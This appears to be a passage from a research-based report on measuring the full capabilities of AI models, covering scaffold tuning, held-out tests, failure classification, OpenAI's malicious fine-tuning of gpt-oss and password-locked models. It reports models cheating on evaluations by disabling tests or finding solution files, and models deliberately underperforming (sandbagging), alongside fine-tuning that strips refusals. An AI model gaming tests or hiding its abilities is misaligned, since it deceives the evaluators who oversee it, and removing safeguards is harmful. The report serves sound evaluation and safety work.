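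The designs in the first table treat each enhancement as either on or off. In this experiment both enhancements were on in both cases, and the 9-point difference came from how developers had fitted them to each other. A test that combines enhancements that different people tuned separately can therefore understate what a team would get by tuning them together.

### Reusing an interaction on another model

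An interaction between enhancements measured on one model may not hold for another. When Liu added reflection to tools, the score fell by 0.072 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and rose by 0.072 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, nearly all the combinations tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Rewording the prompts changed the ranking of combinations on the small model, although tools alone beat the full combination under all three wordings.

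Further training of the same model can also change a scaffold's effect. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged scaffold with two successive versions of a model on household tasks in a text-based game. The scaffold lowered the earlier version's score by 4 points and the later version's by 17. In one task, a bug kept the scaffold from registering that the model had cleaned a sponge, so it repeatedly sent the model back to clean it. The earlier version still finished the task, but the later one ran out of turns, though it could do the task in 14 turns without the scaffold.

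The evaluator has to repeat these measurements for each new model, so the routine should take far fewer runs than testing every combination. With ten enhancements, it is reasonable to run the plain model and each enhancement alone (11 runs), the six pairs among the four enhancements with the largest individual gains, the full set, and the full set with each enhancement removed in turn (10 runs). That makes 28 runs instead of 1,024. The pairs help show where the large gains overlap, and the removals show which enhancements lower the combined score. If an enhancement adds nothing alone but removing it causes a large drop, that suggests a synergy the individual runs couldn't show.

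## Testing all the enhancements together

Testing enhancements alone and in pairs shows which ones are worth putting in the stack. In end-to-end elicitation, evaluators build that stack, improve it on practice tasks, and measure it on tasks that nobody practised on. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose a plain baseline and a scoring rule.
2. Split the tasks into a few for exploring, most for tuning, and a held-out set for the final measurement.
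3. Run the baseline on the exploratory tasks and read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote, did and saw.
4. Fix what went wrong, then tune the prompts, tools and scaffold on the tuning tasks.
5. Freeze the configuration.
6. Run it once on the held-out set.
7. Sort the remaining failures and write up the result.

Reading transcripts mostly guards against scores that are too low because a trivial fault held the model back. The held-out set guards against inflated scores, which can occur when the team picks a lucky configuration or has already seen the test.

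Several public bodies have written guidance on this. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its elicitation protocol in July 2025. In January 2026 the American standards agency NIST released a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, and asked for comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished a best-practice document in July 2026 that builds on the NIST draft and adds more on elicitation. It leaves out tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents among the network's next subjects. METR's 2024 guidelines go into more detail about what to do when an agent's run fails.

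### The baseline and the split

The baseline, which for an agent can be a simple loop with a command line, shows how much the elicitation added. It also exposes faults in the service that runs the model, since one provider may compress the weights or accept less text than another. The network advises checking the exploratory results against the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. METR suggests checking that the model is not noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as following instructions and using tools in the right format, a check that needs no published score.

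The AI Security Institute's checklist asks researchers to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They must keep test material out of the training data and allow for differences between the practice tasks and the final ones. They should also fix egregious failures, give the model suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that could help, including chain of thought. Trying them all is difficult, because even one added sentence can help a lot, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

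*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton, lists the draft's four design principles for a test: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's name for elicitation. Comparability and performance optimisation conflict, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. The network resolves this by asking evaluators to grade every model in the same way but letting them vary prompts and settings when they want to find out what a model can do.

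The network recommends splitting the items into 2 to 5 for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The three sets must not share items, and nobody should look at the evaluation set during tuning. A team with 100 tasks might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning, and 24 for the final evaluation.

These percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the network says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. With thousands of questions, a team can tune on a few hundred and hold out the rest, but agent tasks are usually scarcer. The sample specification for the exploit-writing estimate has 60 held-out exercises, which would require a pool of 200 to 300 under the network's percentages. If a team can't write that many, it probably makes sense to hold out a larger share.

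Random assignment isn't always good enough either. Two exercises that use the same flawed program should go in the same set, or the people tuning the scaffold will already know part of the answer to a held-out task.

### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

You can't tell from a pass rate alone whether a model could solve more tasks with better engineering, or how much each extra bit of engineering would add. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives this as one reason to read transcripts. Another is that software bugs can make a task impossible to solve.

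METR sorts failures into three kinds and treats them differently.

| Kind of failure | What it means | Examples | On tuning tasks | On held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly any task | Refusing on ethical grounds; asking a human for help when none is available; a crash | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
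| Trade-off | Easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | Checking every step so carefully that the token budget runs out; a browsing tool that misreads one website | Fix at least the most important ones, or treat them as spurious | Count as failures, unless treated as spurious |
| Real | No obvious fix | Reasoning wrongly about a difficult idea; losing track of earlier information | Try in good faith to fix them | Count as failures |

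Spurious and real failures are sometimes hard to tell apart. For bad habits, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake is consistently in the same direction. A model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a spurious fault, but one that underestimates some tasks and overestimates others probably has a real one. Failures from not knowing today's date or how the tools work are spurious, because one sentence in the prompt can supply that information for every task. Failing because the model doesn't know an obscure fact that only a single task needs is a real failure.

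METR counts some failed runs, such as refusals, as successes because it wants the score to reflect moderate further work that the evaluator hasn't done. Someone who steals the weights can remove a habit of refusing with a small amount of fine-tuning, so a refusal is very little evidence of what the thief could achieve.

Still, the three ways of handling a spurious failure give different numbers. Suppose a model solves 12 of 24 held-out tasks, and 6 of the 12 failures are refusals or crashes. Counting those 6 as successes gives 18 out of 24, or 75%, but assumes the model would have got everything else in those tasks right. The model solved only two-thirds of the 18 tasks without a spurious failure. If it does equally well on the other 6 after they are fixed and rerun, it solves 4 of them, for a total of 16, or 67%. Rerunning is better when there is time. Counting the runs as successes is quicker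 and errs on the side of caution.

A developer evaluating its own model may prefer a low score on a dangerous task, so METR says that evaluators should not use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score. It also wants an outside reviewer to be able to read the transcripts and confirm that each failure has a written explanation and is of a kind allowed to count as a failure. Two teams could still classify the failures in the same transcripts differently.

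Transcripts also reveal when a model succeeded by cheating. The network lists models that search online for the answers, disable the tests they are supposed to pass, or find solution files left in the test environment. How evaluators score these runs can greatly change the result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

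A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure keeps the score a lower bound, but the score may be well below the model's real ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR is stricter about such reruns than about spurious failures, because a developer could game the test by declaring inconvenient successes spurious. It recommends changing and rerunning a task only if it has a clear bug or if people also find it easier than they originally did.

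### Why the tuning score is too high

Tuning usually means trying many configurations and keeping the one that scores best, which favours lucky ones. Suppose a team compares 20 configurations on 72 tuning tasks, and all of them have a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 72) is 0.059. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best configuration will score about 61%, an apparent gain of 11 points that is due entirely to chance.

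In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because all the configurations face the same tasks and tend to do well on the same ones. But it grows with the number of comparisons, and automated tuning makes it easy to run many. In the scaffold-writing system of Qian and colleagues, a strong model reads the task materials and writes a scaffold for the weaker model. It then tests the scaffold on a validation set, collects the wrong answers, revises the scaffold and repeats the process. Qian and colleagues treat the number of times the system uses the validation set as a measure of efficiency, but each use also gives the system another chance to get a high score by luck.

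For safety, the bigger problem with a small tuning set may be that the team misses real improvements. If one of the 20 configurations has a true rate of 60% and the others have 50%, its typical score is about the same as the highest score the other 19 reach by chance. If the scores are independent, the team would pick the better configuration a little less than half the time. Running the top four or five again, with several attempts per task, takes little extra compute and improves the odds.

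The held-out set removes the inflation because luck on the tuning tasks doesn't carry over to new ones. But it is often too small to give a precise estimate. With 12 successes on 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from about 31% to 69%. The team in the example couldn't tell from this result whether its 61% was real or, if the danger threshold were 60%, whether the model's true success rate was above it.

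Adding tasks narrows the confidence interval, but slowly. At a 50% success rate, the interval is 38% to 62% with 60 tasks and 44% to 56% with 240. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its interval is 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

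Repeating the same tasks reduces the variation that arises because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but not the variation that arises because the team happened to choose these tasks and not others like them. If a model always solves the same 12 tasks and always fails the other 12, ten runs will give exactly 50% every time, and the interval for similar tasks will still be 31% to 69%. But many models aren't that consistent. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, report in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* that the same agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. So both repeats and new tasks are useful. The pilot study can help the team choose between them by giving some idea of which source of variation is larger.

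### Freezing the configuration and running the held-out tasks

A frozen configuration includes the exact model version and provider, the prompts, the scaffold's code, the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget. Evaluators should fix the scoring rule and the rules for handling failures at the same time, before anyone knows which choice would give a higher score.

"Once" here means with one configuration, which can make several attempts at each task. If the team ran all 20 equally good configurations, each with a true rate of 50%, on the 24 held-out tasks and reported the best result, that result would average about 69%. This overestimate is larger than the one on the tuning tasks because there are fewer held-out tasks.

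METR's example protocol lets evaluators extend the final run. A team that wants to be 95% confident that a model is below some threshold runs all the tasks, and if the confidence interval still includes the threshold, it runs them all again. It continues until the interval is entirely below the threshold, or it gives up and treats the model as above it. That default is sensible, since a team that can't afford more runs has to act as if the model is dangerous. The calculation needs a correction for stopping early, because a team that checks after every round has several chances to get a low score by luck and stop. Repeating the same 24 tasks also doesn't show how the model does on other tasks, so a narrow interval can make the team too confident.

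At this stage, a team can still fix spurious failures in ways that would apply to any task, such as restarting a crashed server, but adding a hint after reading a held-out transcript breaks the freeze. Once a team changes its prompts or scaffold because of what it saw in the held-out runs, those tasks have become tuning tasks, and the team needs new held-out tasks for the next measurement. Reusing one held-out set for several generations of models gradually has the same effect, because the people writing the next scaffold have read the old transcripts.

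METR lists a held-out score far below the tuning score as one of its warning signs of overfitting, where the configuration has been fitted to quirks of the tuning tasks. A gap of a few points is normal, as the example with 20 configurations shows. METR suggests testing a less heavily tuned version to see whether the tuning has made the model worse on new tasks. A difference in the kinds of failure is often more informative than the difference in scores.

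The pattern of successes across tasks can reveal other problems. METR groups tasks by how long they take people, from a few minutes to more than a week, and expects success to fall fairly smoothly from nearly 100% on the shortest to nearly zero on the longest. If a model fails many of the easy tasks, the elicitation is probably inadequate. A few successes on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass them.

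### One configuration for everything, or the best for each task

The procedure so far produces one configuration and its average score. But the best scaffold for one task can be the worst for another, as happened with OpenCode on long documents. Evaluators can instead run several configurations and credit the model with a task if any of them solves it.

Counting a task as solved if any configuration solves it gives a higher score, partly because of the extra attempts. Suppose two configurations each solve 12 of 24 tasks, and 8 of those are the same tasks. Together they solve 16. But running just one of them twice might have solved 14, because results vary between attempts. Only 2 of the 4 extra tasks would then come from having two different configurations. With 20 configurations that each have an independent 50% chance on every task, at least one would almost certainly solve each of the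 24 tasks. A fair comparison gives repeated runs of one configuration the same total number of attempts as the combined configurations.

Crediting the best configuration for each task is more realistic for a determined user who has one target and can check whether an attempt worked. Someone trying to exploit one program will try another scaffold when the first one fails. The five programmers in the sample specification are in this position, and they could divide their 50 attempts per task evenly among five configurations. The beginner in biology who can't recognise a sound protocol has to choose a configuration in advance and trust it, so the single best configuration overall represents that user better.

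Some choices between configurations don't need a checker. For example, a team may notice during tuning that one scaffold works on long documents and another on short ones. It can write a rule that picks the scaffold by length, freeze the rule along with everything else, and test the whole setup as one configuration.

Even the best of several ready-made configurations can achieve less than a determined user would. An attacker can spend weeks adjusting prompts and tools to a single target program, whereas a held-out test measures how well a set-up works on tasks it was not tuned for. Testers can partly make up for this by having a skilled person work on a handful of held-out tasks with the model but without the solutions. To judge how much of the success is due to the person, they also need to test people working without the model. Training the model on the target task takes the same idea further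 but raises other problems.

The choice of scaffolds to test also matters. *DCAS* (2026), a study of agents that work from the command line, found that every fine-tuned model it tested did worse with at least one scaffold other than the one used in training. It recommends testing with several scaffolds by default, out of concern that a score from the training scaffold exaggerates how well a model will do elsewhere. For an estimate of the maximum, the higher score is the relevant one, since a user can choose the scaffold that the model was trained with. But outside testers who put every model into their own scaffold may underestimate what some of them can do.

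### When to stop

Elicitation has no natural stopping point. METR's rule is to continue until the team has fixed or patched every spurious failure on the tuning tasks, and has either dealt with all the major kinds of failure or dealt with the top five causes and found that new ones then appear. The rule's main advantage is that it is easy to check from the records. But the number five has no particular justification, and the team could stop before dealing with an important sixth cause.

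METR also asks the team to declare that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. In its example protocol, METR phrases this test as whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score on the held-out tasks. The word "predictably" matters because, if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week, and METR doesn't expect evaluators to rule that out. The OpenAI settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to judge by this test. Anyone who had noticed that the scaffold was discarding the model's reasoning could have predicted a gain, but a team that hadn't noticed could have signed the declaration honestly.

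Many teams will stop when the score stops rising. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that success rises steeply as a scaffold gains a few basic parts, such as a command line and a way to read and write files, and then levels off. It notes that Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, has reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. If this is right, a team can reach the plateau fairly quickly on tasks like these. But a plateau only shows that the team's current ideas no longer raise the score.

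The decision that the estimate informs can also determine when to stop testing. Within a given budget, more elicitation can only raise the best score found. If the held-out score is already clearly above the danger threshold, the team can stop and move on to safeguards, because further work will not change the answer. If the score is below the threshold, stopping early is risky, so the team should spend most of its effort on these cases. This fits advice from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, which AISI summarises as first working out what results would change the next step, then starting with light tests before going deeper. Members of the network have not agreed on what evaluators with little money should prioritise, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists elicitation as part of that open question.

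### What the report must record

The final report should let readers judge how hard the team tried. The network asks evaluators to document each round of tuning, including what they changed, why, and what effect it had, and to record both the settings they kept and those they discarded. The report should state the model version, the provider, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and any remarks by the model that it was being tested. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results, which saves the next team from repeating the same experiments. The number of configurations tried is especially useful because without it readers can't tell how much of the tuning score is due to luck.

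For the example in this section, with invented figures, the core of the report might read:

> We tried 20 configurations on 72 tuning tasks and chose the best, which solved 44 (61%). We fixed the five most common causes of failure and stopped tuning while new ones were still appearing. We froze the configuration on 3 November and ran it on 24 tasks that nobody on the team had seen. It solved 12 (50%, 95% interval 31% to 69%). Six of the failures were refusals or crashes. We fixed those and reran the six tasks, and the model solved four, for a total of 16 (67%, interval 47% to 82%). We know of no easy way to improve this score dramatically, but we did not fine-tune the model for these tasks.

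ISED adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer and explain which users and uses the result applies to. The public version should leave out some details, such as working jailbreaks or answers to questions about weapons, though governments and the developer may need to see them. Most test items should also stay private, because public items can end up in the training data of later models. ISED thinks that only withholding a large proportion of the items substantially reduces that risk.

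### What the full test gives and what it costs

The main advantage of testing all the enhancements together is that the score already includes any overlap or synergy between them. A team can also cover enhancements that have no compute-equivalent gain, and can tune the enhancements to fit each other, as Kim and colleagues did with fine-tuning and scaffold search.

Testing all the enhancements together doesn't show what produced the score, so it gives little help in predicting how the next model will do. Explaining the score requires testing the partial combinations described earlier, and a team can run some of those tests on the tuning tasks while it builds the stack.

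METR designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and around a month. That budget is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but it is more than most outside researchers can afford. Developers also release new models often enough that a month is a long time to spend testing one.

The result also depends heavily on who does the work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that scores on another security benchmark, InterCode-CTF, rose when later teams changed the set-up, as they had on CyberSecEval 2.

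One response is to bring in more teams. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened AI tracks to anyone at two hacking competitions, one of which had 400 teams. Entrants in a competition can together try many more ideas than one team can, and human teams attempt the same tasks. Competitions suit hacking, where success is easy to check, better than biological weapons, where organisers are unlikely to want open entry. The Decoder reports that Palisade Research, which ran the work, recommends competitions as a supplement to standard benchmarks.

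A team can also test its own skill at elicitation. METR suggests running the whole procedure on a *password-locked* model, which developers have trained to act less capable than it is unless the prompt contains a secret password. The team tries to bring out the hidden ability without the password, and someone then compares the resulting score with the model's performance when unlocked. If the team recovers only half of the hidden ability, its estimates for other models deserve less trust. METR calls this check ideal but doesn't require it. The check is partial, since a model may have learned to hide an ability in some other way, or may have one that no password brings out. A more direct test is for another team to try to beat the score afterwards, which METR recommends where possible.

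## Fine-tuning the model for the capability in question

Prompts, tools and scaffolds leave a model's weights unchanged. Someone with a copy of the weights can also train the model on the task they care about, using examples of good work or rewards for success. This is usually the strongest test of what such a person could achieve, because training moves the weights towards whatever works without anyone having to think of the right prompt. One run can stop the model from refusing, improve its tool use and fix the format of its answers. If a developer plans to release a model's weights, or has to allow for their theft, a low score without fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model's maximum capability is low.

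In other cases task-specific training adds little. A customer who can only send queries cannot retrain the model, though a developer may still want to do so as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts could achieve. If the only obstacle is a general one, such as reluctance to do harm, Redwood Research thinks it is enough to prompt a version of the model that complies with every request. A model already trained heavily in the relevant skills also has less to gain.

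The wrong kind of training can hide a model's ability. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. A model trained to copy people might check less often and do worse.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b together with a study by Wallace and colleagues of how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They call their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, but used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which is probably better than anything such an attacker would have.

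"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment of the training settings the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of science questions. The paper then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

The researchers trained the biology version, which had a web browser, on biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts. They trained the hacking version on 264 hacking-competition challenges, giving it a terminal with security tools and a browser with the websites that contained solutions blocked. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and held out the professional-level challenges for testing. They did no extra training for AI self-improvement,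 the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

They also tried several other enhancements, and the results were very different in the two subjects.

| Enhancement | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Training not to refuse | One of the two main sources of improvement | No gain, because the model never refused these tasks |
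| Browsing, with training in its use | The other main source | Little gain: the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it 4% of the time |
| Reinforcement learning on the subject | Some further gain | Slight gain, within the noise |
| Supervised fine-tuning on an internal model's successful solutions | Not reported | No gain |
| Proposing several next steps and picking the best | Not reported | Minor gain |
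| Majority voting | No gain | Not reported |

The largest change came on a set of long-form biology questions. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Testing only the released model would not have revealed what it knew. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though part of its training targeted that task.

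Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gains in hacking to the kind of mistakes the model made. It misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. These are weaknesses in working independently, which OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to do. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also admit that their training set was small and their scaffolds simple, and they mention that other teams have done better with scaffolds that split the work among several agents. The study is therefore much better evidence about what extra training adds than about what a better scaffold would add.

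They report that supervised fine-tuning, picking among next steps and repeated attempts each added at most four percentage points. For repeated attempts this can only hold up to some number of tries. The hacking scores already counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and to go beyond 12 the researchers fitted a curve,

*share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* allows for the model failing in the same way again and again. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. With a *p* of 5%, 12 independent attempts would solve 46% of challenges, but if *α* were 0.5 they would solve only 16%. The fitted curve for gpt-oss implies that it would take 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges, which is far more than a four-point improvement. Wallace and colleagues think so many attempts would deter someone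 attacking a live system unseen, but might be feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws offline.

The researchers also checked whether data filtering had left a gap in gpt-oss's biology knowledge that an attacker could easily fill. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in the main training run, and an attacker could have restored that material if its absence had weakened the model. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. This suggests that more general training on biology would not quickly improve gpt-oss, though the researchers still list such training as something that might have raised its maximum capability.

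### The comparison with o3 and other open models

OpenAI's case that the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below "High", its label for a model that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, depends heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below that threshold. If gpt-oss with every enhancement is weaker than o3, it should be below High too. OpenAI doesn't need to know the most o3 could do with enhancements to make this argument, provided that o3 really is below the threshold as tested.

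The results mostly support it. In biology, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of practical know-how and below it on OpenAI's other tests. The two models were about level on four further sets of questions run by the nonprofit SecureBio. SecureBio also used agent tasks and testing by hand, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 and its answers shallower. In hacking, the fine-tuned version came within three points of o3 on the professional challenges. Without hints, neither model solved any of the five exercises in simulated networks.

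Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open models that attackers could already download. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of these in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. On SecureBio's questions, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The other open models had no malicious fine-tuning, so the study underestimates what they could do. This makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it would be if attackers had fine-tuned all four models, so the study errs on the side of caution about how much danger gpt-oss adds. It also means nobody knows the most the other three could do.

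According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations of open models do not systematically compare them with what is already available, and even a good comparison at release does not show how much harm may follow. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could together take open models past a danger threshold.

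### What METR's review covered

OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on a draft of the method: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR (2025) published its account in October, two months after the release. OpenAI required recommendations to concern elicitation or extra tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something it could do within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the decision to release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed one reference to a confidential draft. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

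METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It counts five of those as implemented:

- OpenAI reran ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, after fixing a version that had overestimated performance.
- It added training data closer to that test.
- It plotted how scores change with more computation per task.
- It described the attacker's assumed budget, expertise and access to data.
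- It reported results for a version trained only not to refuse, which helps to separate refusals from inability.

The sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it has internal thresholds for biology that it registered in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The thresholds matter for the comparison with o3, which METR points out was close to High and beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The claim that o3 was below High, and therefore that gpt-oss was too, seems to depend heavily on that one test.

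METR's table lists eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented, while METR reports that OpenAI counts nine. OpenAI says the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11. It declined to run every test with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. It also declined to measure how far an open model could fill in for stronger closed models where those refuse. It reasoned that the result would have revealed little, because closed models rarely refuse the harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. That is reasonable for those tests, but it leaves out a fairly obvious strategy for an attacker, who could use a better model for most of the work and gpt-oss for the steps the better model refuses.

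The estimate can also miss fine-tuning done by someone other than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the result. The study did not cover the start-up because it has more resources than the assumed attacker, but the attacker can download its version once it is online. For published weights, a ceiling based on one attacker's budget can therefore be too low, even if the study measured perfectly what that attacker could do alone.

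### Testing the method on abilities that researchers hid

Nobody knows the most gpt-oss can do, so the study cannot show how much ability its fine-tuning missed. Researchers can measure this on models whose ability they hid themselves, such as the password-locked models that METR suggests for checking a team's skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses such models to measure how much hidden ability different kinds of fine-tuning recover.

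The models had 7 billion parameters and imitated a much weaker model when the password was missing. The tasks were writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering exam questions from MMLU.

On tasks that call for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from one area of a subject usually recovered performance in the others too, even when each area had its own password.

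The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below its own hidden ability, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise with any model that is more capable than the source of its demonstrations.

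Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell whether an answer is right. It recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining bugs, but only when the locked model already got some answers right, because training cannot reward successes that never occur. It did worse on the maths problems, where models that imitated a very weak model produced too few correct solutions. After brief fine-tuning on demonstrations of middling quality, reinforcement learning often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than it did alone. A team with little time should therefore probably fine-tune on the best examples it can get, even if only a few, and then apply reinforcement learning.

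Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful hacking transcripts from a precursor of o3 and got no improvement. Given the results above, if gpt-oss had a lot of hacking skill just below the surface, good demonstrations would probably have brought some of it out. Transcripts from a different model can be hard to imitate, but having gpt-oss reword them first didn't help either.

The experiments hid abilities behind a password, which is a very simple method, and abilities hidden in real models may be harder to reach. In a toy experiment, small models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that acquired it later. Greenblatt and colleagues also stress that the method tests only for abilities that some prompt could bring out, so it cannot estimate what tools or large amounts of new training would add. Any model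 might underperform on purpose in a way that no such experiment reproduces, which makes every estimate of a model's maximum ability less certain.

A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), proposes restoring hidden ability by changing particular attention heads, which are small components inside the model. The method aims to raise the score of a model that is hiding ability while barely changing the accuracy of one that isn't. The second aim adds a useful check, because an elicitation method that damages honest models would make their scores too low, and a test on locked models alone might not reveal that.

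### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by drawing out an ability the model already had or by teaching it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that models with and without the ability may score the same before any fine-tuning. But an attacker with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability with very little data, whereas teaching a new one takes more data, and the effort is easier to predict.

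They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. The measure adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicts each new answer than the finished model would on average:

*information absorbed = sum over examples of (loss on first seeing the example − average loss of the final model)*

The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given the model's predictions, so it is small when the model gave that answer a high probability. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2 bits per example and finishes with 0.1. If the loss drops to 0.1 after a single example, the model has absorbed 1.9 bits, and the training has almost certainly brought out an ability it already had. If the loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the model ends with the same score but has absorbed about 950 bits, so the training seems to have taught it the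 ability. An early drop can also come from learning the answer format, so it doesn't prove that the model had a hidden skill.

*Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands closes 95% of it. Nearly anyone who has the weights could make such small changes.

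Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line differently, by asking whether the model could already produce the behaviour within a practical budget. They point out that reinforcement learning usually keeps the new model close to the old one. Training then multiplies the old model's probability of each answer by *exp(R/β)*, where *R* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the two models close, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

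Suppose the model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and training gives a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With *β* at 0.2, training raises the success rate to about 13%. With *β* at 0.1, it rises to about 96%. Even the larger gain may not be a new skill, because someone with a reliable checker could have let the original model try 1,000 times and had a 63% chance of getting a correct answer. Evaluators should therefore sample the untrained model many times before crediting training with a new ability. Li and Liu use the term "creation" only for cases where such sampling fails, for example because the task needs a long chain of unlikely steps, or information that only a tool or new data can supply.

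The line between drawing out a behaviour and teaching it depends on the budget, since a behaviour that cannot be reached in 100 attempts may be reached in 100,000. This is one reason not to make a ceiling depend on that line. If the actor could hold the model's weights, the ceiling should include both what training draws out and what it teaches, up to the actor's budget and the data the actor could realistically collect. An attack does no less harm because the attacker had to teach the model part of the skill. If the actor can only send queries, the ceiling should exclude fine-tuning but still include long prompts and tools that supply missing knowledge.

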